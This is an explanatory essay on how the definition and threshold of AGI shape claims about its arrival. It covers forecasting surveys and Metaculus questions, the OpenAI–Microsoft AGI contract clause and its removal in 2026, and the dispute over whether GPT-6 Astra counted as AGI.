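But these results also reveal a weakness in Bachman's argument. METR's staff agreed well enough to tell that the models' work was poor, and developers could use judgments like theirs as rewards. If judges could not agree at all, nobody could show that the AI had fallen short. The argument works best for tasks between these extremes, where experts recognize good work but their judgments are too slow, expensive or inconsistent to train on. Those problems make progress harder but don't set a permanent limit. If AGI is defined by the median person, average work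 would also be enough. Bachman proposes restricting the definition of AGI to tasks where professionals agree on what good work is, which would make AGI reachable.

Rare tasks give a separate argument for the same conclusion. Suppose the most common kind of task makes up half of all work, the next kind a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on without end. If a system masters one more kind each year, its share of the work follows the curve C(t) and never reaches 100 percent, because some rarer kind always remains.

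But people fail at rare tasks too. A person who can do the eight most common kinds of task can handle 99.6 percent of the work, and the system overtakes them in its ninth year. The argument rules out a machine that can do everything, but not one that can do as much as a person.

This argument is stronger against a definition that requires matching every human specialist, because people collectively can do far more rare tasks than any one person can. People may also be better than models at improvising. In 8 percent of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, models gave the solution to a familiar puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of responding to the question as written.

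### Waymo's record

Waymo's driverless cars still make mistakes, but they pass a threshold set at the average human driver by a wide margin, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes by the company's own count. They would fail a threshold of never injuring anyone, as would human drivers as a group.

The company also issued two safety recalls in 2026, and one still had no fix at the end of November, according to Carscoops in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026). A software fault can affect a whole fleet, whereas a bad habit is usually limited to one driver. Similarly, one badly chosen picture can defeat 15 of 18 language models. When engineers find a fix, they can apply it to every car.

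An average can also hide a weakness in unusual situations, such as the freeway construction closure that several Waymo cars entered. Suppose 90 of every 100 injury crashes by human drivers happen in routine traffic and 10 in unusual situations. A driverless fleet with 3 routine crashes and 15 unusual ones would have 82 percent fewer crashes overall, but 50 percent more in unusual situations. Waymo's overall figure cannot rule this out. Such a fleet would meet a threshold set at the average human driver, but not one that required matching people in every situation.

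## Forecasting questions: how a date for AGI depends on the chosen threshold

A stricter threshold for AGI means a later date, and the gap can be decades even when the same people make both forecasts. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median answers were that machines could already do 21.5 percent of the tasks that people are paid for, and would be able to do 40 percent in five years, 60 percent in ten, 90 percent in 25 and 99 percent in 50. These answers put AGI in 2043 if it means 90 percent of tasks, and in 2068 if it means 99 percent.

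The answers roughly follow the curve C(t). Between years 25 and 50, the share of tasks that only people can do falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, so it halves about every seven and a half years. At that pace, machines would be able to do 99.9 percent of tasks in 2093 but would never reach 100 percent. Someone who required AGI to do every task could therefore use these answers to argue that it will never come, even though the respondents were hardly pessimistic about AI.

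A forecast without a threshold can't be scored. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes a yearly *State of AI Report* with predictions for the next twelve months, and the final prediction in the October 2026 edition is "AGI 2027". Benaich grades old predictions in public (two of the previous year's ten came true, five partly did and three failed). But Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), points out that the prediction includes no definition of AGI.

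### Metaculus's two questions

The forecasting website Metaculus has two AGI questions with detailed criteria. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020), usually called the weak AGI question, sets the easier standard. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) sets a harder one, known as strong AGI. Each question asks when somebody will publicly announce a single system that can do four things.

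| Question | What the system must do | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Probably met, but the contest has ended |
| Weak | Score 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to | Met |
| Weak | Match the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Score reached, training condition doubtful |
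| Weak | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | No known demonstration |
| Strong | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who try to unmask it | No known demonstration |
| Strong | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from human-readable instructions | No known demonstration |
| Strong | Average 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each subject | Average reached, minimum doubtful |
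| Strong | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on the first try | Probably within reach |

In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, counted three of the weak question's four items as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, although the question requires one system to meet every item. GPT-3 also scored below 90 percent on Winograd schemas when OpenAI released it. These objections matter little now, since a leading model of late 2026 could presumably manage all three tasks.

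The question's detailed conditions are a bigger problem. The Loebner Prize, a yearly Turing test contest, last took place in 2019, and no program ever won its silver medal. Metaculus resolved a separate question about when a program would win that medal as "Ambiguous". The limit of ten SAT exams in the training data was a sensible guard against memorized answers in 2020. Developers now train models on much of the internet, which contains far more than ten, so a strict reading would disqualify nearly every leading model, however good it was at mathematics.

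The remaining requirement is Montezuma's Revenge. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a personal web page, argues that the weak question "seems resolved in spirit" since 2020 and stays open mainly because of this game. Specialist programs had by then learned to play it well, but only after billions of frames of practice. The question's limit of 100 hours is about 22 million frames at 60 frames a second. The limit is therefore more than a technicality, because it tests how efficiently a system learns, much as ARC-AGI does. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a leading model might pass, but somebody would have to run the test and decide whether a model that has read dozens of guides to the game is really learning it.

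On October 26, 2026, the weak question was still open, and Metaculus gave a median date of September 3, 2027. Forecasters put a quarter of the probability before September 23, 2026, a date that had already passed. Taken at face value, the forecast implies at least a one-in-four chance that a qualifying system already existed but had not been confirmed. Some forecasters may not have updated their forecasts, however.

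The strong question was also open in early December, with a Metaculus median of April 15, 2030. Its Turing test is much harder than the ones machines have passed. Jones and Bergen's longest conversations lasted fifteen minutes and used only text, and a judge can try to expose a commercial model by asking for something its developer forbids. The MMLU item is flawed because a model that knew the right answers could still score below the required 75 percent in virology. Gema and colleagues found in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that 57 percent of the virology questions they checked contained errors.

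Critics disagree about whether the strong question is too strict or too lenient. A system that could do all office work would fail it if it couldn't build the Ferrari. But Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has copied Barnett's criteria and also hosts a small market called *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* Traders there gave a 76 percent chance that the market's creator would not feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI. They made this prediction years ahead, so it can't be explained by embarrassment at a machine's success.

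### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The best-known survey of AI researchers shows how much wording can matter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers collected in the fall of 2023 from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. The survey asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. It asked another 774 when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, and their combined forecast did not reach 50 percent until 2116.

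If both questions are taken literally, the second date can't be later than the first, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Both questions told respondents to ignore jobs where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, not what employers will adopt. The same gap of more than sixty years appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't specific to one sample.

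Grace and colleagues don't know why answers to the two questions differ, but they suggest several possible causes. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may have thought about adoption despite being told not to. Those asked about occupations also had to consider four specific jobs first, including surgeon and truck driver, and then name one that they expected to be among the last to become automatable.

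That last step seems to me the likeliest culprit.

Someone who pictures the hardest job is estimating when machines will master the last one, but a person who reads "every task" may picture a typical task. If machines had a 90 percent chance of mastering each of 20 occupations by some date, and the chances were independent, they would have only a 12 percent chance of mastering all 20.

The form of the question also affected the date. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they expected a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of success. For machines that could do every task, their combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance in 17 years. The others gave the probability of success by fixed years, and their combined forecast reached 50 percent in 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines the two forecasts.

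Another of the survey's forecasts was much too late. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem like the Riemann hypothesis, but it took about three. Their forecast implied a date of 2050, which was oddly a few years after they expected machines to be able to do every task.

### The newest survey

Grace's team ran its survey again in 2024, and according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* the results were due "soon", but the newest comparable figures come from a different panel. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers given in April and May 2026 by AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at prediction. To count as AGI in this survey, a commercial system must outperform the 90th percentile professional on at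 least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' figures therefore imply a 40 percent chance of agreement by 2050 (half of 80 percent), rising to 50 percent in the late 2050s.

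The question relies on the panel's verdict instead of a test. This avoids arguments about Atari games but can add further delay, because a system could meet the definition for years before most of the panel agreed that it did.

The panel answered before Astra and the Riemann proof, but AI was already progressing faster than some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts. The median expert expected the longest 80 percent time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

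### A family of thresholds

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues treat these conflicting dates as answers to different questions. They distinguish what AI can do from how widely people deploy it and how far it transforms society. Their own definition of AGI, which is close to OpenAI's, concerns what AI can do. They note that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s, earlier than either date in the survey of researchers.

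Sarma and colleagues explain the 2116 date by saying that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability, but Grace and colleagues had told respondents to consider only capability. Language models wrote most of the RAND draft, which Sarma and colleagues checked and revised. The misreading supports Grace and colleagues' suspicion that some respondents made the same mistake.

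Definitions don't explain all the disagreement over dates. Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they share a definition. They advise governments to stop arguing over one date and choose events that would make them revise their plans. One example is AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own. With Astra's time horizon at about a work week and doubling every 3.6 months, AI could do this within months, at least at a 50 percent success rate, and a government that waited for everyone to agree on AGI might miss it.

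### Does the date keep receding?

If AGI always stays out of reach, its expected date should get later by about a year every year. Let r be the number of years by which the forecast date gets later for each year that passes. At r = 1, AGI always stays the same number of years away. At r = 0, the date doesn't change, and if r is negative, the date gets earlier. If r stays constant below 1, a date that is first forecast to be R years away arrives after R/(1 − r) years. For example, a date forecast to be ten years away that slips by six months every year arrives after twenty years.

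| Forecast | Early median | Later median | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, every task | 2061 (made in 2016) | 2047 (made in 2023) | −2.0 |
| AI researchers, every occupation | about 2138 (2016) | 2116 (2023) | −3.1 |
| Metaculus, weak question | 2028 (October 2022) | September 2027 (October 2026) | −0.2 |
| Metaculus, strong question | 2040 (October 2022) | April 2030 (December 2026) | −2.5 |

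The 2138 date comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported that researchers expected full automation in 122 years. All four dates moved closer, the opposite of what the asymptote claim predicts.

Shorter periods can give a very different impression. Around December 2024, the Metaculus median for the weak question was December 2026. By about June 2026, forecasters had pushed it back to June 2028, so the predicted date was still about two years away and the goal seemed to be receding as fast as time passed. Four months later, the median had moved earlier by more than nine months.

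The strong question's median also moved later and then back. It went from April 4, 2030 in early 2025 to October 2033 by that fall, and by December 2026 it was within two weeks of the original date. The forecast wait for AGI by these criteria was therefore nearly two years shorter than in early 2025.

The survey medians also change sharply from one survey to the next. Between 2016 and 2022, the median date by which every occupation could be automated moved about 26 years later, and then it moved 48 years earlier in a single year. Expectations seem to react strongly to recent news, and the 2023 survey followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

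Older predictions fit the asymptote claim better. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some from as early as the 1950s. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. If forecasters always say "in about twenty years", the predicted date moves back one year every year (r = 1). But most of the predictions fell outside that range, and they came from different people with different ideas of human-level AI. The pattern is better evidence that forecasters habitually choose such dates than that machines face a limit.

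A steadily receding forecast date wouldn't show that AGI is unreachable. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI has a 7 percent chance of arriving in any given year, however many years have passed without it. The median date is then about nine and a half years away. Each year that passes without AGI leaves the yearly chance unchanged, so the median date moves a year later. Yet the same forecaster is 97 percent sure that AGI will arrive within fifty years.

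### The disagreement in November 2026

In 2026, some forecasters moved their dates much earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Over three months, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the change came from lowering the threshold. Impressed by Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo decided that an AI this valuable to a company would need an 80 percent time horizon of one year instead of three. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that alone would make the date about six months earlier.

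The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its fast progress in mathematics. The same month, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027.

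In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. But Erdil also gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would improve itself so rapidly that it surpassed every human expert before 2029. Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 are forecasts for different thresholds. AI could match the best expert in every field some years before machines could do all the work that people do, especially the physical work.

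They still disagree about substance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares Erdil with Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's coauthors, and finds that they differ crucially in how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress toward AI that can do everything. Because of this difference, two people who expect the same benchmark scores next year can disagree by decades about when such AI will arrive. High scores in mathematics, for example, may reveal little about progress in most other work, where results are harder to check.

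### What a forecast can show

Recent experience favors the forecasters with earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies tended to overestimate it, and only slightly. This is a good reason to move the 2050 median earlier. It's weaker evidence about when AI will master the last few tasks, since forecasters could have underestimated all progress so far and still be right that some remaining tasks will take much longer.

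A median date also can't show that a goal is reachable. It summarizes what forecasters believe, and they could all have overlooked the same obstacle. If one system meets all four weak criteria in 2027, that will show the threshold was reachable, whatever anyone had predicted. But if the question stays open, even for decades, that won't prove the threshold is unreachable.

The median expert in these surveys left a 20 percent chance that there would be no agreement before 2100 that AGI had been reached. This may be the survey result most relevant to the claim that AGI can only be approached. It could reflect a belief that AI will level off, but also the possibility of a war, a ban on further development, or a panel that can't agree on a definition. A survey could separate these explanations by asking experts how likely AGI would be if research continued undisturbed and an agreed test determined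 whether it had been reached.

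## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft: a threshold written into a contract

OpenAI and Microsoft signed a contract in 2019 under which AGI would end some of Microsoft's most valuable rights. The companies revised the terms several times and dropped AGI as a trigger in April 2026, before anyone had invoked it.

### What the original clause did

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In return, it received exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial license to OpenAI's technology, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents from a later lawsuit. But the license covered only "pre-AGI" technology. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI as saying that AGI would be "excluded from IP [intellectual property] licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Under that wording, Microsoft could keep using older models but had no right to the one that counted as AGI.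 Fortune (2024) described a harsher rule, under which the whole license would expire once AGI was reached.

OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide whether a system was AGI. It had to consult Microsoft, but Siegler still calls the arrangement a huge conflict of interest because the board would be ruling on its own company's obligations.

The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Its definition of AGI, given in *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, is almost word for word the one in OpenAI's Charter. That wording leaves room for argument. When Musk first sued in 2024, he contended that GPT-4 could be viewed as AGI, as Bloomberg's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission* reported. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 an AGI score of 27 percent.

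### A definition in dollars

In 2023, the year Microsoft invested another $10 billion, the companies made the threshold stricter. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a report on the new terms from The Information, a technology news site. OpenAI, then a "capped-profit" company, limited how much its investors could earn. Under the 2023 agreement, it would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

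According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, a system had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work as well as meet the profit threshold. A narrow product that earned $100 billion would therefore not have counted, nor would a machine that could do every human job if competition from similar machines kept its profits low.

The reported wording concerns the ability to earn $100 billion, rather than actual earnings, which an accountant could check. Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone* reports that OpenAI projected revenue of $4 billion for 2024 and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. OpenAI's board might still have declared AGI based on a forecast, years before the money came in, and Microsoft might have disputed that forecast.

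The threshold may also have been rising. At the trial, Musk's lawyer produced a January 2023 memo in which Microsoft's president projected a $92 billion return on the company's investment. GeekWire reports that a footnote showed this figure growing by 20 percent a year from 2025. After four increases it would be $191 billion. The published reports don't settle whether the definition of AGI used the same figure. If it did, the companies had agreed to a threshold that rose every year, whatever happened to the technology.

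### From a panel to a calendar

The companies took the final decision away from OpenAI's board in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but it announced that the declaration would be "verified by an independent expert panel" (OpenAI, 2025). In the announcement, OpenAI did not name the panel's members or specify the evidence they would consider or the definition they would apply. The restructuring also removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, so a definition based on those caps would have needed a new reference point.

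The same agreement made a declaration of AGI matter less. Microsoft's rights to models and products now lasted through 2032 and included "models post-AGI", so a declaration could no longer end its access to the technology it was selling. The table compares Microsoft's terms under this agreement with those announced six months later.

| Microsoft's right | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
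| Use of OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, even after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive license, and exclusive hosting of OpenAI's programming interface | Until AGI | Ended |
| Access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

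Between these two agreements, on February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced a large investment by Amazon. In a joint statement with Microsoft that day, OpenAI (2026) said that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged", again without publishing the definition.

The process lasted another two months. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced, without mentioning AGI, that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took the phrase to mean that the clause was dead, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) called it "an apparent reference" to the clause. GeekWire reported that the companies had removed a clause that could have cut Microsoft off from future models.

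### How much was the vague wording to blame?

Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a column published shortly before the April agreement, predicted that such an unclear trigger would almost inevitably lead to a dispute. It asked, for example, whether anyone could measure performance at "most" valuable work without deploying the system, and what would happen if legal or ethical concerns slowed its use. The two chief executives also used very different thresholds in public. In late 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed. Earlier that year, Microsoft's Satya Nadella had said the real benchmark would be 10 percent growth in the world economy.

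The column compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster such as a hurricane strikes. After a 2008 hurricane, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought in court for five years over what the bond covered. Newer bonds tend to use triggers that are easier to observe, such as the wind speed at a named place.

OpenAI and Microsoft made similar changes when they added a sum of money in 2023 and a panel in 2025. This suggests that they found the original wording inadequate, though neither has said so. But vagueness alone doesn't explain why they gave up on the panel after six months, since they could have published criteria for the panel or chosen a measurable substitute for AGI.

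### Who would gain from a declaration?

OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue. If revenue were $50 billion a year, for example, having AGI verified a year earlier would save OpenAI $10 billion. Microsoft would lose the same amount and, because it owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, would recover at most 27 cents on the dollar through its shares. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to insist that it was still some way off.

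Amazon's investment may have added to OpenAI's incentive to declare AGI. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) described terms still under negotiation, in which Amazon would pay $15 billion upfront and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock market listing. ABI Research says only that the rest of the investment in the final deal depends on "certain conditions". If AGI was one of them, declaring it could have brought in money from Amazon while ending payments to Microsoft.

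The independent panel was a sensible answer to this conflict of interest, and it is the best evidence that the companies took the problem seriously. It protected Microsoft from a premature declaration but did nothing to prevent a late one, because under the announced terms it had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI.

These documents contain no sign that OpenAI tried to exploit the clause. Altman's podcast remark had no contractual effect, and in the February statement both companies confirmed that Microsoft's exclusive license remained in force. The threat of a declaration may still have helped OpenAI in negotiations, but the published record doesn't show that it did.

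The incentives help explain why a clause like this is easier to sign than to remove. In 2019, Microsoft could expect to lose little by giving up its rights to AGI if it thought AGI was remote, while OpenAI could value the concession highly. Removing the clause later is harder if they still disagree. Suppose OpenAI owes $10 billion a year for five years, but the payments stop once the panel verifies AGI. If OpenAI sees a 20 percent chance of that each year, before that year's payment is due, it expects to pay about $27 billion in total. If Microsoft sees a 5 percent chance, it expects to receive about $43 billion. No fixed payment would satisfy both, so they would need to trade something else as well.

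### Cloud computing and capital

The companies did trade other things in April 2026. OpenAI gained the right to sell all its products through any cloud provider, and a cap on its payments to Microsoft. According to GeekWire, The Information put the cap at $38 billion, which is 20 percent of $190 billion in revenue. Microsoft gained payments that a declaration of AGI could not stop, and it no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of its own sales of OpenAI's products. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes the end of that share as Microsoft's compensation for losing exclusivity.

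Amazon's investment in OpenAI had made Microsoft's exclusivity awkward. Under the February terms, if OpenAI and Amazon built a product together, the product's basic requests to OpenAI's models still had to run on Microsoft's cloud. Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with both Amazon and Google. Amazon moved quickly to offer OpenAI's models on its own platform once the April agreement allowed it.

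OpenAI's need for money had threatened the clause much earlier. In December 2024, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing removing it because it could make it hard to raise enough from Microsoft or other technology companies. Data Center Dynamics's summary of the report quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI would have "picked a different structure" if it had known how much capital it would need. Microsoft also had strong leverage in these negotiations because OpenAI needed its approval to restructure.

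Microsoft had its own reasons to loosen the partnership. *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the company had begun to feel constrained and wanted to show that it could build superintelligence itself. In October 2025, it had won the right to pursue AGI independently.

The documents support these commercial explanations best. They include a reported plan to remove the clause to help with fundraising, and an agreement that exchanged exclusivity for other benefits. In the April announcement, OpenAI gave "flexibility, certainty" and "greater predictability" as reasons for the change. The lack of predictability came partly from the clause's vague wording, because an investor can't value a company without knowing whether it will owe a fifth of its revenue next year. But even with a clear definition of AGI, that investor would have had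 to guess when it would be reached.

### An official finish line

People can create a threshold for their own purposes by agreeing that a certain event counts as reaching it. Many countries treat people as adults from their eighteenth birthday, though people don't mature overnight. Similarly, if the expert panel had verified a declaration by OpenAI, then for the purposes of the contract AGI would have arrived on a definite date.

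This is a practical answer to the claim that AGI will never be reached because its threshold is undecidable. Companies that buy experimental drugs often agree to pay more if the US Food and Drug Administration approves the treatment by a certain date. The buyer and seller don't have to settle whether the drug is good enough, because they rely on the regulator's decision. A panel on AGI could play the same role, but it would need members, criteria and procedures, which a drug regulator already has.

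A threshold set by contract binds only those who agree to it. Critics could have accepted that the panel's verdict ended Microsoft's revenue share and still denied that the machine was generally intelligent. Their case would have been particularly strong if the panel had applied a definition based on investors' profits.

The 2023 change also gives some support to the moving-threshold version, since the companies added a demanding condition as AI was improving. But they presumably added it to protect an investor's returns, not because a machine had met the old definition. By 2026, they had stopped using a threshold for AGI at all.

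The companies chose calendar dates because they found them workable in a contract, so the choice doesn't show whether they thought machines could reach AGI. If both had been certain that AGI was unreachable, the clause would have been harmless to Microsoft, and neither would have had much reason to negotiate over it. After the Amazon deal, Altman told CNBC that AGI was a "near-term thing" and that OpenAI was therefore no longer making deals that stopped when it arrived. Altman had an interest in telling investors that AGI was close, but one would expect the opposite explanation from someone who thought it could only be approached.

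According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, Altman said in October 2025 that it was more useful to aim for "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and to define what that meant, than to try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. That goal needs a threshold too, but OpenAI can choose one without Microsoft's agreement. By September 2026, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke about the arrival of AGI, the company's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether he was right.

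## GPT-6 Astra: the dispute over whether AGI arrived in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had trained on Nvidia chips, on September 3, 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, closed the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, but neither he nor Brockman named a test that Astra had passed.

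### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman's claim was more tentative than the headline that AGI had arrived. He told reporters that people looking back might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model." In The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), he leaves it "up to the reader to decide" but adds, "I think we're there." According to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect, now that the clause with Microsoft was gone, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

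He said more in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognize as AGI, but that it "hasn't played out like that at all". He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold", a prediction about public opinion that a poll could check.

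Huang wrote without hedging on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived." According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the firm that built OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. OpenAI's official account, by contrast, did not use the term at the launch. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay that called for extreme caution and predicted voluntary slowdowns.

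Huang had made the same announcement in March, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* He defined AGI then as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that the September post did not mention this definition. The analyst Gil Luria told her that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that this was "a hypothetical" until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, had done it. So nobody had shown that Astra met Huang's March definition.

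### What testers had and had not tried

The AGI Society, which is linked to the field's conference and journal, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) a week after the launch. The Society found no generally accepted test of AGI, so it compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed since 1950. The table starts with the Society's list and adds results that other testers have published.

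| Proposal | What the machine must do | Astra's standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Pass for a person in written conversation | Evidence from earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers cannot explain from its design | Evidence from earlier GPT models only |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | 99.9% with one harness, 62.7% with another |
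| METR's time horizon | Complete long computer tasks | About a work week at 50% success; no pass mark |
| Piaget-MacGyver Room | Pass any test that can be built from the objects in a room | No known run |
| Coffee Test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar house | No known run |
| Robot Student Test | Earn a university degree alongside human students | No known run |
| Employment Test | Do the jobs that people are paid to do | No known run |
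| Anytime Universal Intelligence Test | Adapt to many automatically generated environments | No known run |

Nobody had tried most of these tests on Astra, so it had not failed them. Some need a robot body. Earning a degree takes years, and OpenAI replaced GPT-6 with GPT-6.2 in 11 weeks, so a model would be obsolete long before it finished.

The scores OpenAI published vary widely. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software, and 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line. None of these benchmarks has a score that counts as AGI. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*, OpenAI did not include results on one of its own benchmarks of economic work at launch.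 The omission is awkward because OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work.

The AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with what other systems did. Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra formalized and checked it.

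*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Astra came third in the general ranking by the firm Artificial Analysis, five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If Astra's breadth made it AGI, Fable 5.1 presumably qualified too, but Huang credited only Astra with reaching AGI.

### Ten tasks and a bet

Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours, complaining of "no evidence and no definitions". He pointed to a list of ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which he had published in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The two agreed there that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result would not depend on progress in robotics.

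| Level of ability | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber discoveries; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

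If AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage therefore needs at least a 91 percent chance of winning to break even. Forecasters in early 2025 gave him a 17 percent chance, according to Metaculus's *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

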